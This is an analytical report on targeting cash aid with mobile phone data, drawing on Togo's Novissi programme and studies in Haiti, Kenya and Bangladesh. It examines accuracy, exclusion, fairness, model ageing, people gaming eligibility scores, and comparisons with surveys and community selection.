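Under the phone score, more than half of the poor get nothing, and more than half of the money goes to people outside the poorest 29%. In every 1,000 people, a lottery would reach about 84 of the poor, the canton rule 96 and the prefecture rule 113. The phone score reaches 23 more than the prefecture rule but still misses 154.

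The study also reports an "accuracy" of 69% for the phone score, which is the share of all decisions that were right, (136 + 556) / 1,000. This is a poor guide to performance because most people aren't in the target group, and leaving them out counts as a correct decision. A programme that paid nobody would be right about 710 of the 1,000 people, an accuracy of 71%.

Most of the 154 "non-poor" recipients were under the international poverty line, then $1.90 a day. By the PMT's estimates, 87% of those selected in the rural simulation were under it. That is about 252 of the 290 recipients, including about 116 of the 154. The high share partly reflects how widespread poverty was, since 76% of everyone surveyed was under the line. Even so, the rural programme's errors consisted largely of paying a poor person ahead of an even poorer one.

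### Problems with the measure of poverty

The 47% shows how often the phone score agreed with a formula. Nobody measured consumption in the 100 cantons. The formula's 48% fit with consumption comes from the whole country, where differences between town and village improve the fit. In a test on rural households only, the formula found 54% of the poorest 29% by consumption, so even a phone score that matched it perfectly could miss nearly half of them.

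The formula also includes the prefecture where a household lives. The researchers point out that this gives the prefecture rule an unfair advantage in the rural test, because the rule uses information that is already part of the measure of poverty. Some of the phone score's success may likewise come from inferring where people live and reproducing what the formula assumes about those places. Its most important features included the share of a person's calls made from particular prefectures, and a model with location features alone had a correlation of 0.35 with the PMT, compared with 0.41 for all features.

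The researchers also used a second formula as ground truth. It was fitted only to rural households and accounts for just 17% of the variation in rural consumption. Under this formula, recall barely changed for the phone score (46%) or the two geographic rules (40% and 34%), but it rose from 30% to 46% for the asset index. Motorcycle ownership dominates that index, and the rural formula counts motorcycles while the general one doesn't, which probably explains much of the rise. The phone score therefore outperforms the geographic rules under both formulas, but outperforms the asset index only under the general one.

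The researchers also reran the national simulation on its 2,306 rural households, judging each method against measured consumption. The phone score identified 43% of the poorest 29%, compared with 37% for the prefecture rule, 36% for the canton rule, 44% for the asset index and 54% for the PMT. It made about a tenth fewer exclusion errors than the geographic rules. The households came from all over rural Togo, not only from the poorest cantons, and their phone records were from 2018 and 2019. Even so, 43% is probably a better guide than 47% to how well phone scores find rural people who consume little.

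### Losses before the score is used

To benefit from the score, people first needed a voter card, access to a phone, a SIM card with recent activity, a reason to try to register and the ability to complete the registration. Aiken and colleagues estimated how many people were excluded at each step.

Between 83% and 98% of adults had a voter card. The range is wide because Togo's last census was in 2011, and estimates of the adult population run from 3.7 to 4.4 million.

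About 245,000 subscribers tried to register. After allowing for those who lived outside the chosen cantons, this amounts to 40% of the 528,562 registered voters there. The researchers call this step "programme awareness", but it measures attempts to register, so the people missed at this step also include those who had heard of Novissi but didn't try. The figure was low even though the team briefed village leaders, bought radio advertisements, put up posters in hundreds of communities and sent hundreds of thousands of text messages.

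Of the people who tried to register, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. They had to answer five questions in a text menu, which requires some reading and familiarity with phones.

Finally, the researchers could compute a score for a SIM card only if it had made at least one call or sent at least one text between March and September 2020. Of the SIM cards that people registered in November and December, 27% had done neither. Some were probably new, and others were spare cards that families used to register a second or third person.

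This requirement weakened one of the programme's safeguards. Innovations for Poverty Action explained that people without a phone could buy a SIM card, which costs much less than a phone, and register by putting it into someone else's phone. But a card bought in October had no record for the months that the model used, so its owner could register but had no score with which to qualify.

Multiplying the estimates gives a rough idea of the combined effect on poor registered voters:

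0.40 × 0.72 × 0.73 × 0.47 ≈ 0.10

By this calculation, the programme selects about one in ten. The calculation doesn't need a separate step for phone ownership, because the 60% who didn't try already include people without access to a phone. It assumes that the steps are independent, so that poor people are as likely as anyone else to try, to succeed and to have recent records, which is unlikely to be true.

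The researchers therefore also followed their phone survey respondents living in the chosen cantons through the same steps. The right-hand column covers only the poorest 29%.

| Step | Rough chain | Poorest 29% in the phone survey |
|---|---|---|
| Has a voter card | Starting point | 99.8% |
| Tries to register | 40% | 61% |
| Succeeds | 72% | 79% |
| Has recent phone records | 73% | 100%, by design |
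| Qualifies by phone score | 47% | 61% |
| **Passes every step** | **10%** | **29%** |

The survey result is almost three times as high, for several reasons. The survey included only people with an active phone, so its result doesn't count losses from having no phone or no recent records. Among poor people in the survey, 61% tried, compared with 45% of everyone surveyed. And 47% of all registrants in this sample passed the score, instead of 29%, which raises recall even if the ranking is no better.

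The two sources conflict on whether poverty made people more likely to register. A separate estimate from the programme's records suggests that 35% of voters with scores below the cut-off tried to register, slightly less than the 40% for all voters. People who answer a 40-minute phone survey may also be more likely than others to respond to a text about cash aid. The share of poor voters who passed every step is probably between 10% and 29%, and the lower figure better accounts for people with little or no phone use.

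Under either estimate, a better algorithm alone would still leave out many poor people. In the rough chain, the share of poor people reached would rise from 10% to 21% if the score had identified every poor person correctly, and to 25% if the score had stayed the same but every poor voter had tried to register. In the phone survey, either change would raise the share from 29% to about 47%. These figures ignore the budget, which also limited how many people could be reached. The first 57,000 places covered about 11% of registered voters in the chosen cantons, so even perfect selection could have reached only 37% of the poorest 29% of voters at that stage. The programme later grew to about 138,500 recipients.

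Registration also helped narrow the pool to poorer people. The average person in the survey had an estimated consumption of $1.62 a day. The average was $1.45 among those who tried to register, $1.43 among those who succeeded, and $1.28 among those the phone score then selected. The decision to apply lowered the average by 17 cents, and selection by the score lowered it by 15. If a programme reported only its final list of recipients, both reductions would appear to come from the algorithm.

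### Who owns a phone

In the 2018–19 survey, 85% of Togolese households had at least one phone, but only 65% of adults owned one themselves. The household figure is the one that programmes tend to quote, and it hides large differences between people:

| | Women | Men | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 53% | 79% | 65% |
| Rural areas | 33% | 71% | 50% |

Phone ownership had probably risen by the time of the rural programme, but a 38-point gap between rural women and men is unlikely to have closed in two years.

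The people missing from phone data are also poorer than those in it. Households that gave interviewers a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person per day, compared with $1.75 for households that gave none. Women headed 45% of the households that gave no number and 24% of those that gave one. Some of the households that gave no number may have had a phone but preferred not to share the number.

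The national simulation left out households that the researchers could not match to phone records, about a third of the sample. This could greatly overstate recall. Suppose that 680 of 1,000 households have phone records and 320 don't, and that 25% of the first group and 40% of the second are poor. Then 170 poor households have records and 128 don't. A score that finds half of the 170 reaches 85 of the 298 poor households, so its recall is 50% among households with records but only 29% among all households. The poverty rates in this example are invented, but the direction of the error is clear. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only phone users, and that nobody without a phone could have received mobile money under any targeting method.

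### Shared phones and SIM cards

Some people who don't own a phone use someone else's. Aiken and colleagues measured this sharing using records from Togo's two mobile networks for October 2020, just before rural registration opened. Each record identifies the SIM card and the phone slot that held it. They counted a SIM card as shared if it appeared in more than one slot during the month, and a slot as shared if it held more than one SIM card.

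By these definitions, 22% of SIM cards and 7% of slots in the country were shared. Among people who registered for the rural programme, the figures were 33% and 12%. After the researchers allowed for how often people called, they found that:

- Rural SIM cards were 10 percentage points more likely to be shared than urban ones.
- Slots linked to women were 1.8 points more likely to be shared than those linked to men, while SIM cards showed no clear difference by sex.
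- People under 30 shared more than older people.

When a couple uses one phone and one SIM card, the records look exactly like those of one person, so these measures miss this common kind of sharing. They also wrongly count people as sharing when they move a card between the two slots of their own phone or buy a new phone during the month. The researchers believe the total is an underestimate. Surveys that ask people directly tend to find more sharing. In Rwanda in 2009, 39% of women and 25% of men told interviewers that they shared the phone they were speaking on.

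A few slots held enough different SIM cards to distort averages. Of about 105,000 slots linked to registrants, 165 held more than 1,000 in a single month. The researchers suggest that these may be payphones, which their owners rent out to people who have only a SIM card. People who rely on a payphone may call more or less often depending on when it is available and what its owner charges.

Sharing SIM cards causes problems for a programme like Novissi, because it scores each card but pays individual people. If a farmer and his mother share a card, their combined calls may make them look too well off to qualify. Only one of them could apply with the shared SIM card, because each SIM card could register only one voter card.

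Field staff also found that in homes with a single phone, the husband often owned it but registered with his wife's voter card, because women received more money. In the programme's records, the wife applied, qualified and was paid, but her score was based on her husband's calls and the money went to his phone. The records don't show whether she had any say in spending it. Paying women more may therefore have increased the number of women on the list by more than the number who controlled the cash.

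Payments seem to have increased sharing as well. In January 2021, SIM cards in the group that had received money were 1.9 percentage points more likely to be shared than those in the group still waiting. A lottery had formed the two groups, so the payments probably caused the difference. Aiken and colleagues suggest that programmes could let any number of people receive money through one phone, but warn that this might make it easier to register other people fraudulently.

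### The fairness audit

Aiken and colleagues also tested whether the phone score treated some groups worse than others. They compared household heads by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children, using the national survey and measured consumption. They relied on two measures:

parity gap = share of the group selected − share of the group that is poor

rank error = (predicted rank − true rank) / number of people

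Ranks run from poorest to richest. If a woman is the 200th poorest of 1,000 people and the model places her 500th, her rank error is 0.30, and she looks richer than she is. A group whose rank errors are mostly positive will tend to miss out on aid.

Poverty rates differed between groups. The poorest 29% included 26% of female household heads and 29% of male heads. By ethnic group, they included 43% of Moba heads, 34% of Kabyè, 25% of Ewé and 23% of Kotokoli. A fair method should therefore select a larger share of Moba households than of Ewé households.

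The researchers found that the phone score did not systematically overestimate women's wealth relative to men's, and did not produce significant exclusion errors for any ethnic group, religion, age group or type of household. There were small differences between groups. No method had perfect parity, and the geographic rules produced the largest gaps. This is to be expected where ethnic groups live in different regions, because selecting whole districts includes or excludes much of an ethnic group at once.

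This is good evidence against a large, obvious bias, but a parity gap of zero means only that the programme selected the right number of people from a group. If 43 of 100 Moba households are poor and the programme selects 43, the gap is zero even if only 20 of those selected are poor and 23 poor households get nothing. Rank errors reveal some of these mistakes, but a group's typical rank error can be zero while many of its members are ranked far too high or far too low.

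The sample also included few households from the smaller groups. Moba-headed households made up about 5% of it, or roughly 200, and about 90 of them were poor. If the score identified half of those 90 as poor, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points in either direction, so a moderate disadvantage could easily go unnoticed.

The audit by sex has a further weakness, because interviewers recorded one phone number per household without noting whose it was. The score for a household headed by a widow may come from her son's phone, and the audit would still count it as a result for women.

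The audit also tested the national simulation, not the rural programme, because the phone survey did not cover all of these characteristics. The phone survey did record sex, and its results are less reassuring. Women made up 19% of the poor people who registered successfully but 17% of the poor people whom the score then selected. The score selected 61% of poor registrants overall, so these rounded figures imply that it selected about 54% of the women and 62% of the men. The survey weights some respondents far more heavily than others, so the gap may be partly or wholly chance. It is still large enough to test properly, and a programme that repeats the method could do so with its own registrants.

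### What equal error rates leave out

Even a score with identical error rates for women and men can reach far fewer women, because error rates describe only people who have a score. Take 1,000 poor women and 1,000 poor men in rural Togo, and suppose that only phone owners can apply, that all of them do, and that the score finds 47% of the poor in both groups:

- 330 of the women own a phone, and the programme reaches 155 of them.
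- 710 of the men own a phone, and the programme reaches 334 of them.

A poor man is more than twice as likely as a poor woman to receive money, yet an audit of the score would find no difference between the sexes. Borrowed phones and shared SIM cards would narrow the gap, but nobody has measured by how much. The audit would also miss the exclusion of people who can't read the registration menu or have no voter card. A fairness audit that starts with phone records can't detect harm to people who have none, so a programme also needs to compare its recipients with a survey that includes people without phones.

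J-PAL's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Togo's Emergency Cash Transfer* summarises the audit as finding that the algorithm did not unfairly exclude women or any ethnic, religious or age group. That is a reasonable summary for household heads with phone records, but it is not a finding about Togolese women in general.

In response to concerns about exclusion, the researchers say that phone scores should supplement proxy means tests and community selection, not replace them, and are most useful in a crisis or where other data are missing or out of date. J-PAL likewise advises against replacing traditional methods with phone scores when there is enough time and data to use those methods. The researchers add that paying by mobile money, which reduced contact during the pandemic, would have excluded people without phones however recipients were chosen. In their view, using phone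 data additionally excluded only people whose SIM cards had no recent activity.

This is a fair defence of Togo's choice in 2020, when every other method the government considered would have missed more of the rural poor. But the requirement for recent activity mattered, since 27% of registered SIM cards failed it. A supplement also helps only if people can apply another way. The researchers recommend other ways to register, an appeals process and manual enrolment, but rural Novissi had no way to pay people who could not use mobile money.

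The team had planned to interview recipients, their neighbours and village leaders in person in early 2021, and to compare the phone score with a PMT and community selection. A new wave of COVID-19 forced them to postpone the survey indefinitely. The published error rates therefore come from simulations on surveys completed before the first rural payment, not from a check on the people the programme paid or turned away.

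## Using the scores over time: ageing models, changed behaviour and programme effects

Togo began scoring its rural applicants about two months after the survey used to train the model. A permanent programme has to keep scoring people for years, while tariffs change, apps replace phone calls and applicants learn that their phone use affects whether they get money.

### Two ways a model goes out of date

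*Data drift* is a change in the phone habits themselves. Suppose that only 5% of subscribers used mobile internet at the time of the training survey, and that nearly all of them were well off. If 40% use it three years later, many of them will have habits that were rare in the training data, and the model's predictions for them will be less reliable.

If cheap smartphones caused the increase, many of the new internet users are poor. Using mobile internet is then a much weaker sign of wealth than it was, but the model still classes these users as well off and rejects them. This is *concept drift*, a change in the link between phone use and poverty. *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) points out that the two can happen together and are often hard to tell apart.

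Analysts can detect data drift from phone records alone by comparing this month's features with those in the training data, but they have to survey people again to detect concept drift.

The damage also depends on the eligibility rule. If a price cut lowers everyone's predicted consumption by 20 cents a day, the ranking stays the same, so a programme that pays the lowest 29% still picks the same people. A programme with a fixed cut-off of $1.25 a day would accept many more people.

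### How much accuracy Togo lost

The 2022 study of Novissi tested the effect of using a model or phone records that were about 18 months old. The share of correct decisions fell by 4 to 6%, and precision, the share of selected people who are poor, fell by 10 to 14%. In the national simulation, a fresh phone score found 50% of the poorest 29%, only slightly more than the 48% that the programme could have found by paying everyone in the poorest cantons. A relative loss of 10 to 14% would reduce the phone score's result to between 43% and 45%, erasing that lead. Maps of poor cantons also go out of date, but probably more slowly.

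Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, describe the same problem as a fall in rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.35 for a model trained two years before its use. They also tested a nine-month gap during the pandemic. A model trained on the later survey explained 4.9% of the variation in the PMT, and one trained nine months earlier explained 3.0%. That comparison is only suggestive because the older model was trained on all kinds of subscribers in the poorest cantons, while the newer one was trained on the same narrow group of eligible people used to test both.

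### The Haitian panel

Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues followed the same people over time, which few studies of phone data have done. Interviewers visited 4,267 Haitian households in 2018, and 2,869 of the participants gave a phone number. The researchers called those participants in April 2021. They could match 505 people across both surveys and the records of Haiti's largest mobile operator. They built an index from the same 14 assets each time and trained gradient boosting models on call, text, airtime and mobile money features.

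The intervals below are rough calculations from the sample size, because the study gives none.

| Training data | Wealth predicted | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 survey | 2018 | 0.438 | 0.36 to 0.51 |
| 2018 survey | 2021 | 0.366 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| 2021 survey | 2021 | 0.318 | 0.24 to 0.39 |

According to the abstract, the old model did 15 to 30% worse than a model trained on the second survey. But in the results table, the retrained model had the lowest correlation of the three. The abstract's range roughly matches the old model's decline from 2018 to 2021, when its correlation fell by 16% and the share of variation it accounted for fell by 32%.

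Phone data seem to have predicted wealth less well in 2021 than in 2018, although the intervals overlap. The study doesn't show that the model's age was the cause, or that retraining would have helped. If wealth had become harder to predict from phone records, an old model and a new one would both have done worse.

The comparison between the two models isn't fair either. The old model had apparently been trained on the 2018 wealth of the same 505 people whose 2021 wealth it then predicted. Since people keep many of their possessions for years, this probably made its predictions more accurate. The retrained model, by contrast, predicted the wealth of people left out of its training. A fair test would train both models on one group of people and compare how well they predict the 2021 wealth of another group.

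The panel gives more information about how people's lives changed. Only 41% of those in the poorest fifth in 2018 were still there in 2021. Survey errors explain some of this movement, but even a list of recipients based on perfect scores in 2018 would have been badly out of date by 2021.

Phone habits also shifted differently for rich and poor. The number of towers a person used on weekdays was the old model's most important feature. Between the two periods, its average rose from 25 to 31 in the third of people who had been poorest in 2018, but only from 70 to 73 in the richest third. A model trained in 2018 would treat the poorer group's extra towers as a sign of wealth. Some of these people may really have become richer, so the change is not proof of concept drift.

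The researchers suspect that the pandemic and the spread of WhatsApp contributed, but had not yet tested WhatsApp's effect. Poorer and less educated people were also more likely to drop out of the panel. The results therefore reveal little about people who change their numbers often, whom a programme would find especially hard to score.

### How often to update

The best evidence on when to update a poverty model comes from survey-based formulas. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) trained a proxy means test (PMT) on one survey round and measured how well it identified the poorest households in later rounds. It used 25 rounds of surveys from Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Peru, Tanzania and Uganda that returned to the same households over several years.

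For a programme covering 30% of households, an up-to-date proxy means test had an error rate of 37.1%. Each year without an update added an average of about 1.7 percentage points, so the rate would be about 46% after five years. The yearly increase ranged from 0.8 points in Tanzania to 3.9 in Uganda, so the average is a poor estimate for any one country.

The researchers separated two causes. *Data decay*, where the registry still lists a motorbike that the family has sold, added about 1.85 points a year. *Model decay*, where the formula still counts a motorbike as a sign of wealth after cheap imports have arrived, added about 0.65. The two partly overlap, so their combined effect is smaller than the sum.

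Phone data avoids most data decay, because operators' records update automatically and a programme can compute new features every month without visiting anyone. Model decay remains and may be faster than 0.65 points a year, since phone habits probably change faster than roofs and family sizes. Nobody has measured model decay for phone data over several years and countries.

Updating is worthwhile when it costs less than the money that would otherwise go to the wrong people. Take a programme that pays out $100 million a year, and suppose that its model decays by 0.65 points a year. With no update, an extra $0.65 million goes to the wrong people in the second year and $1.3 million in the third. A new consumption survey costs $1.3 million, the median in *Moving targets*. The average yearly cost of surveys and misdirected money is then:

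- $1.3 million with a survey every year;
- $0.98 million with a survey every two years;
- $1.08 million with a survey every three years.

Two years is the cheapest interval in this example. *Moving targets* made a fuller version of this calculation, including the cost of revisiting every household, and concluded that most real programmes should update both the formula and the household data every one to three years. Programmes typically wait five to eight years. The calculation counts misdirected money but not the hunger of families the programme wrongly rejects, which is a reason to update sooner.

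A short phone survey costs far less than a consumption survey. The one in Rwanda cost $12,000, so a programme could afford to repeat it every year. But if the phone survey uses a PMT as its ground truth, as Togo's did, retraining on new interviews only fits the model to an ageing formula. The programme also needs a new consumption survey from time to time to correct the formula.

### Why a good ranking can miss change

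Even an up-to-date model can fail to detect that a person's living standards have risen or fallen. Suppose 80% of the variation in living standards comes from lasting differences between people and 20% from temporary ups and downs. A score that captured all of the lasting part and none of the temporary part would have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with current living standards. That would be far better than any phone model so far, yet the score would contain no information about who had lost their job last month.

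A ranking also doesn't show changes that affect everyone equally. If a drought makes every household in a district poorer by the same amount, the order stays the same. If a programme always selects the lowest 29%, the size of its list can't show that poverty has risen.

Analysts at the World Bank found a similar failure in models that use one household survey to fill gaps in another. Housing, education and possessions hardly change when a shock hits, so the models predict no change in poverty. More sophisticated algorithms didn't solve the problem, because the inputs lacked the necessary information. Phone use can change faster than housing, so only a direct test can show whether models based on it have the same weakness.

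### The Togo cash trial

Such a test was possible because a lottery decided who received Novissi payments first. In May 2021, most people in the early group had received their payments, while the late group had received nothing and did not know that money was coming. Aiken and colleagues surveyed both groups by phone, using interviewers who didn't know which group a person belonged to, and obtained 9,511 usable interviews. They estimated the effects of the cash first from the survey answers, then from answers predicted from each person's phone records.

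The researchers tried this with two models. One was trained on a survey completed before the payments, as a ministry's existing model would have been, and the other on the May 2021 survey. They applied both to more than 48,000 subscribers. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Survey answers | Model trained before payments | Model trained on 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food security | 0.064 | −0.003 | 0.005 |
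| Mental health | 0.072 | No data | 0.028 |
| Perceived economic status | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.001 |
| All seven outcomes combined | 0.061 | No data | 0.015 |

The survey gains were modest. An effect of 0.064 would move a typical person from the middle of the food security ranking to just above the 52nd percentile. The evidence for gains in food security and mental health was strong, but the gain in perceived status could more easily have been due to chance. People who had received money may also have described their lives too favourably, which would exaggerate the gains.

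The phone predictions missed the gain in food security entirely, and because they covered so many subscribers, their margin of error was narrower than the survey's. A ministry relying on them would have concluded, from a seemingly precise estimate, that the money had not improved food security. The second model, which explained only 0.2% of the variation in people's mental health answers, showed a small gain in mental health, less than half the survey's. J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, which summarises the version published in 2025, also concludes that the phone data did not give reliable estimates of the programme's effects.

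Aiken and colleagues considered several explanations:

- **The cash barely changed phone use.** Ten easily understood measures of phone use changed by only 0.01 to 0.06 standard deviations. When the researchers trained a model to tell from phone use who had received cash, its AUC was about 0.52, hardly better than guessing.
- **The people were too alike.** Everyone in the trial lived in a poor canton and had a low phone score. This helps to explain why even the PMT was hard to predict, but not why food security was harder still.
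- **Hunger has less to do with place.** Phone models partly infer wealth from location. Differences between cantons were at least four times as large for the PMT, relative to differences within cantons, as for food security and similar measures.
- **Phone use may follow long-term wealth more than recent meals.** The researchers could not test this directly.

Noisy survey answers are an unlikely explanation for the whole failure, since the same answers were good enough to reveal the gains.

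The choice of ground truth also affects whether a phone score can detect a programme's effects. The cash had no measurable effect on the PMT, which consists mostly of lasting household traits, so even a phone score that reproduced the PMT perfectly would have shown no benefit.

The researchers left mobile money out of their main analysis because the programme paid people through it. When they added it, the AUC for identifying recipients rose to 0.998 because the model could detect the payments. When a programme scores its recipients again, a model that treats incoming mobile money as a sign of wealth may classify them as no longer poor because they received aid. The programme should remove its own payments from the records before computing new scores.

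### The same failure in Haiti

A second comparison gave a similar result. *Probing the limits of mobile phone metadata for poverty prediction and impact evaluation* (*Journal of Development Economics*, 2025) grew out of a chapter in the dissertation *Essays on the Economic Impacts of Mobile Phones in Haiti*. The chapter studied an emergency cash programme by comparing households just above and below the eligibility cut-off. These households should be nearly identical apart from the payments.

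Surveys showed that the cash improved food security and made people's diets more varied, but predictions from phone data showed no statistically significant effect. The predictions also could not accurately distinguish recipients from non-recipients before the programme began, so the problem was not limited to detecting change. The same algorithms did markedly better in a more diverse Haitian population. According to the chapter, they likely did worse in this study because the people in it were similar to one another.

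Two trials are too few to rule out detecting a programme's effects with phone data. Both involved people with similar levels of poverty, and Togo's payments were small. The effects of larger payments might be easier to detect, but evaluators would have to confirm that with a survey before relying on phone data alone.

### When people change their behaviour to qualify

*Gaming* occurs when people who know about the score change their phone use to get a better decision, whereas drift happens whether or not anyone knows about the score. With gaming, a model trained on ordinary behaviour is used to score behaviour that people have adjusted to influence the result.

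Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, proposed a method for predicting these adjustments and building them into the model. A person gains money by changing a habit but also pays a cost in effort or inconvenience. Suppose that a rule pays β cents for each extra text, and that sending d more texts than usual costs the person ½cd² cents. The person's net gain is

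βd − ½cd²

which is largest when d = β/c. A bigger reward produces a bigger change, and a habit that is costly to change moves less.

An ordinary regression picks the weight β that best fits people's natural behaviour x. The new method picks the weight that will fit best after people have responded. With one feature, it minimises the average of

[y − α − β(x + β/c)]²

where y is the outcome the programme wants to predict and α is a constant. In practice c varies between people, and this variation causes most of the trouble. If everyone sent ten extra texts, the analyst could subtract ten from each person's total. When some people find it easier to change their habits than others, the score partly measures skill at gaming, so the method usually gives less weight to habits that are easy to change.

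### The Kenyan experiment

The researchers tested the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded how people used their phones and offered them a new challenge each week. In some weeks, participants received the same payment whatever they did, so the researchers could see how they normally behaved. In other weeks, the app paid them to change one habit, for example by offering 12 shillings for each incoming call, which showed how hard that habit was to change.

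Texting habits were much easier to change than calling habits. The latest full version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), estimates a cost parameter c of 0.035 for sending texts and 0.480 for making calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their habits as those at the 10th.

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people who used their phones like, for example, a high earner. The ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.625 cents for each call made. By the formula above, a typical person should send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 / 0.035) but make only about one more call (0.625 / 0.480). The new method cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents and kept most of the reward for calls.

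The researchers randomly chose whether each person saw the rule. The table gives the typical error in payments across all the challenges, which covered income, intelligence and other traits.

| | Ordinary rule | Rule designed for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants saw the rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The new rule, even when people could see it, had an error only 9% above that of the ordinary rule kept secret. A programme can therefore explain its decisions without accepting the full loss of accuracy. For the income challenge alone, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

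Secrecy limited gaming in these weekly challenges. When people had to guess how to look like a high earner or an intelligent person, their habits moved in the rewarded direction 38.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% when they could see the rule. But the rule may not stay secret in a programme that runs for years. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's rules and took $30,000 in a day.

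Frequent retraining isn't a reliable defence either. In a simulation with severe gaming, the researchers retrained an ordinary model a thousand times, and its weight on the habit that was easiest to change kept switching between high and low. Each version looked accurate until people responded to it.

Most aid programmes couldn't run a months-long experiment to measure how hard each habit is to change. The study's 2026 online appendix tests a cheaper method, asking people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. The survey-based estimates gave about four-fifths of the predicted improvement in accuracy for the income rule, but none for the intelligence rule. The researchers calculated these figures from their model of behaviour and did not try the survey-based rules on participants.

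### How far the Kenyan results apply to aid

The experiment resembled digital lending more than aid. Its rules were simple formulas with at most three features, and phone use accounted for under 3% of the variation in income. Aid programmes use many more features, and their models have no simple weights. This makes their rules harder to guess but also harder to protect with this method.

Aid applicants also have a different incentive from borrowers, because they want to look poor rather than reliable. If people believe that heavy phone use disqualifies them, they may call relatives less, stop buying airtime or avoid mobile money. Participants in Nairobi responded less to penalties for using their phones than to rewards, so people might do less of this kind of gaming. But five months of payments are worth far more than one week's challenge. An applicant could also register with a spare SIM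 card that has few calls on it, which would cost almost nothing.

Novissi avoided most of this problem in its first rural round because it scored people on phone records from before registration opened. Any programme can do the same once, but by the second round people know that their phone use affects their scores, and the records cover months in which they could have changed it.

### Effects on work and other decisions

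People may respond to eligibility rules by giving up more than a few phone calls. Pritadrajati studied cash transfers that Indonesia introduced in 2005, 2008 and 2013 to compensate households for cuts in fuel subsidies. In the first year after the later programmes, employment fell by about 2% relative to its average, and formal employment fell by about 8%. Recipients became less likely to enter formal jobs, while few people left them.

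The payments did not shrink as earnings rose, so taking a formal job would not have reduced the current benefit. But the later rounds used employment status and occupation to rank households. Based on the pattern of jobs, Pritadrajati suggests that people near the cut-off feared losing future aid if the government could see their income. The effects were modest and short-lived. Similarly, formal employment in Uruguay fell where eligibility depended on registered earnings.

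Nobody knows whether an opaque phone score would have a weaker or stronger effect. People who can't work out the rule may not bother to adjust to it, or they may avoid anything that could make them look richer, including a formal job, a smartphone or a mobile money account. Checking eligibility more often could add to the pressure, since every month's behaviour would count.

A programme could study this by randomly varying what it tells applicants about the score, then asking them a year later about their work and phone use. Phone records alone can't show whether someone made fewer calls because they were saving money, trying to qualify for aid or using WhatsApp instead.

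### When to re-survey and when to retire a model

No study has tested an update schedule for phone-based models, so the schedule below is a judgement based on Togo's losses after 18 months and the one-to-three-year interval in *Moving targets*.

A programme should set each model to expire 12 months after its training survey ended, and should not use it to enrol anyone after that date without a new survey. It should run the new survey sooner if a disaster strikes, tariffs change sharply, the scoring rule leaks or the monthly features differ greatly from those in the training data.

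The new survey should cover a random sample of the people the programme is meant to serve, including those it rejected and those without phones. Analysts then compare three methods on the same people at the programme's real quota: the old model, a model retrained on part of the new survey, and a simple rule such as paying everyone in the poorest districts. Neither model should have been trained on data from the people in the test. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* warns that the model that performs best within one year can be inaccurate in another, so this check is needed even if the old model scored well on the original survey.

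| Result on the new survey | Action |
|---|---|
| The old model does about as well as the retrained one, and both beat the simple rule | Keep the old model for another year |
| The retrained model is clearly better than both the old model and the simple rule | Replace the old model |
| Neither model clearly beats the simple rule | Stop using phone scores |

The test sample must include enough poor people for the results to be informative. With 1,000 test interviews and a poverty rate of 29%, recall has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, roughly the size of the loss that Togo's figures imply. With 3,000 interviews, the margin is about 3 points. Comparing the methods on the same people helps, because an unusual sample affects all the methods.

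The programme should not remove someone from aid because of a new score alone. It should ask the household first, because a rise in the score may come from the payments themselves, a new tariff or a borrowed phone. Neither trial found that phone predictions could reliably detect real improvements in people's lives. If the programme can't afford the new survey, it should stop enrolling people by phone score when the model expires.

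## Deciding between phone data, surveys, community selection and universal payments

A programme that gives up phone scores must choose recipients another way or pay everyone. The alternatives differ in how many poor households they find, what they cost and whether people consider them fair. In Bangladesh, Aiken and colleagues compared phone data, a proxy means test (PMT) and community selection on the same households, and they believe they were the first to do so.

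### The Bangladesh comparison

GiveDirectly and the government planned to pay the poorest 21% of households in three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar. In February and March 2023, interviewers listed about 106,000 households in 201 villages. They also measured consumption in a random sample of 5,006 households, which served as the ground truth. The researchers then ranked households in three ways:

- **Phone data.** All four mobile operators in the area supplied 1,578 features per phone, computed from records for March to July 2023, without releasing the raw records. A gradient boosting model predicted consumption from the features. The 6% of households without usable records went to the end of the queue.
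- **PMT.** A LASSO regression predicted consumption from 45 traits, such as household size, roof material and land.
- **Community selection.** In November 2023, 12 to 25 residents of each neighbourhood met and arranged cards, one per household, along a string from poorest to richest. They knew that the lowest 20% would each receive about $9.

The researchers trained the two models on three-quarters of the surveyed households and tested all the methods on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits.

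| Method | Recall | Rank correlation with consumption | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMT | 52% | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Ten-question scorecard | 42% | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Asset index | 40% | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Phone data | 32% | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Private ratings by neighbours and the household itself | 31% | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Community meeting | 26% | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| Poorest local areas | 24% | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Random choice | 21% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

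Among 100,000 households, 21,000 would be poor by this definition. The PMT would find about 10,900 of them, phone data 6,700, the meetings 5,500 and a lottery 4,400. The programme used phone scores to select the 22,000 households it paid. If the test results hold for those households, about two-thirds were outside the poorest 21%.

GiveDirectly states in its summary of the pilot that phone targeting "matched survey-based methods", but later acknowledges that the PMT was more accurate. The PMT's recall was 20 percentage points higher.

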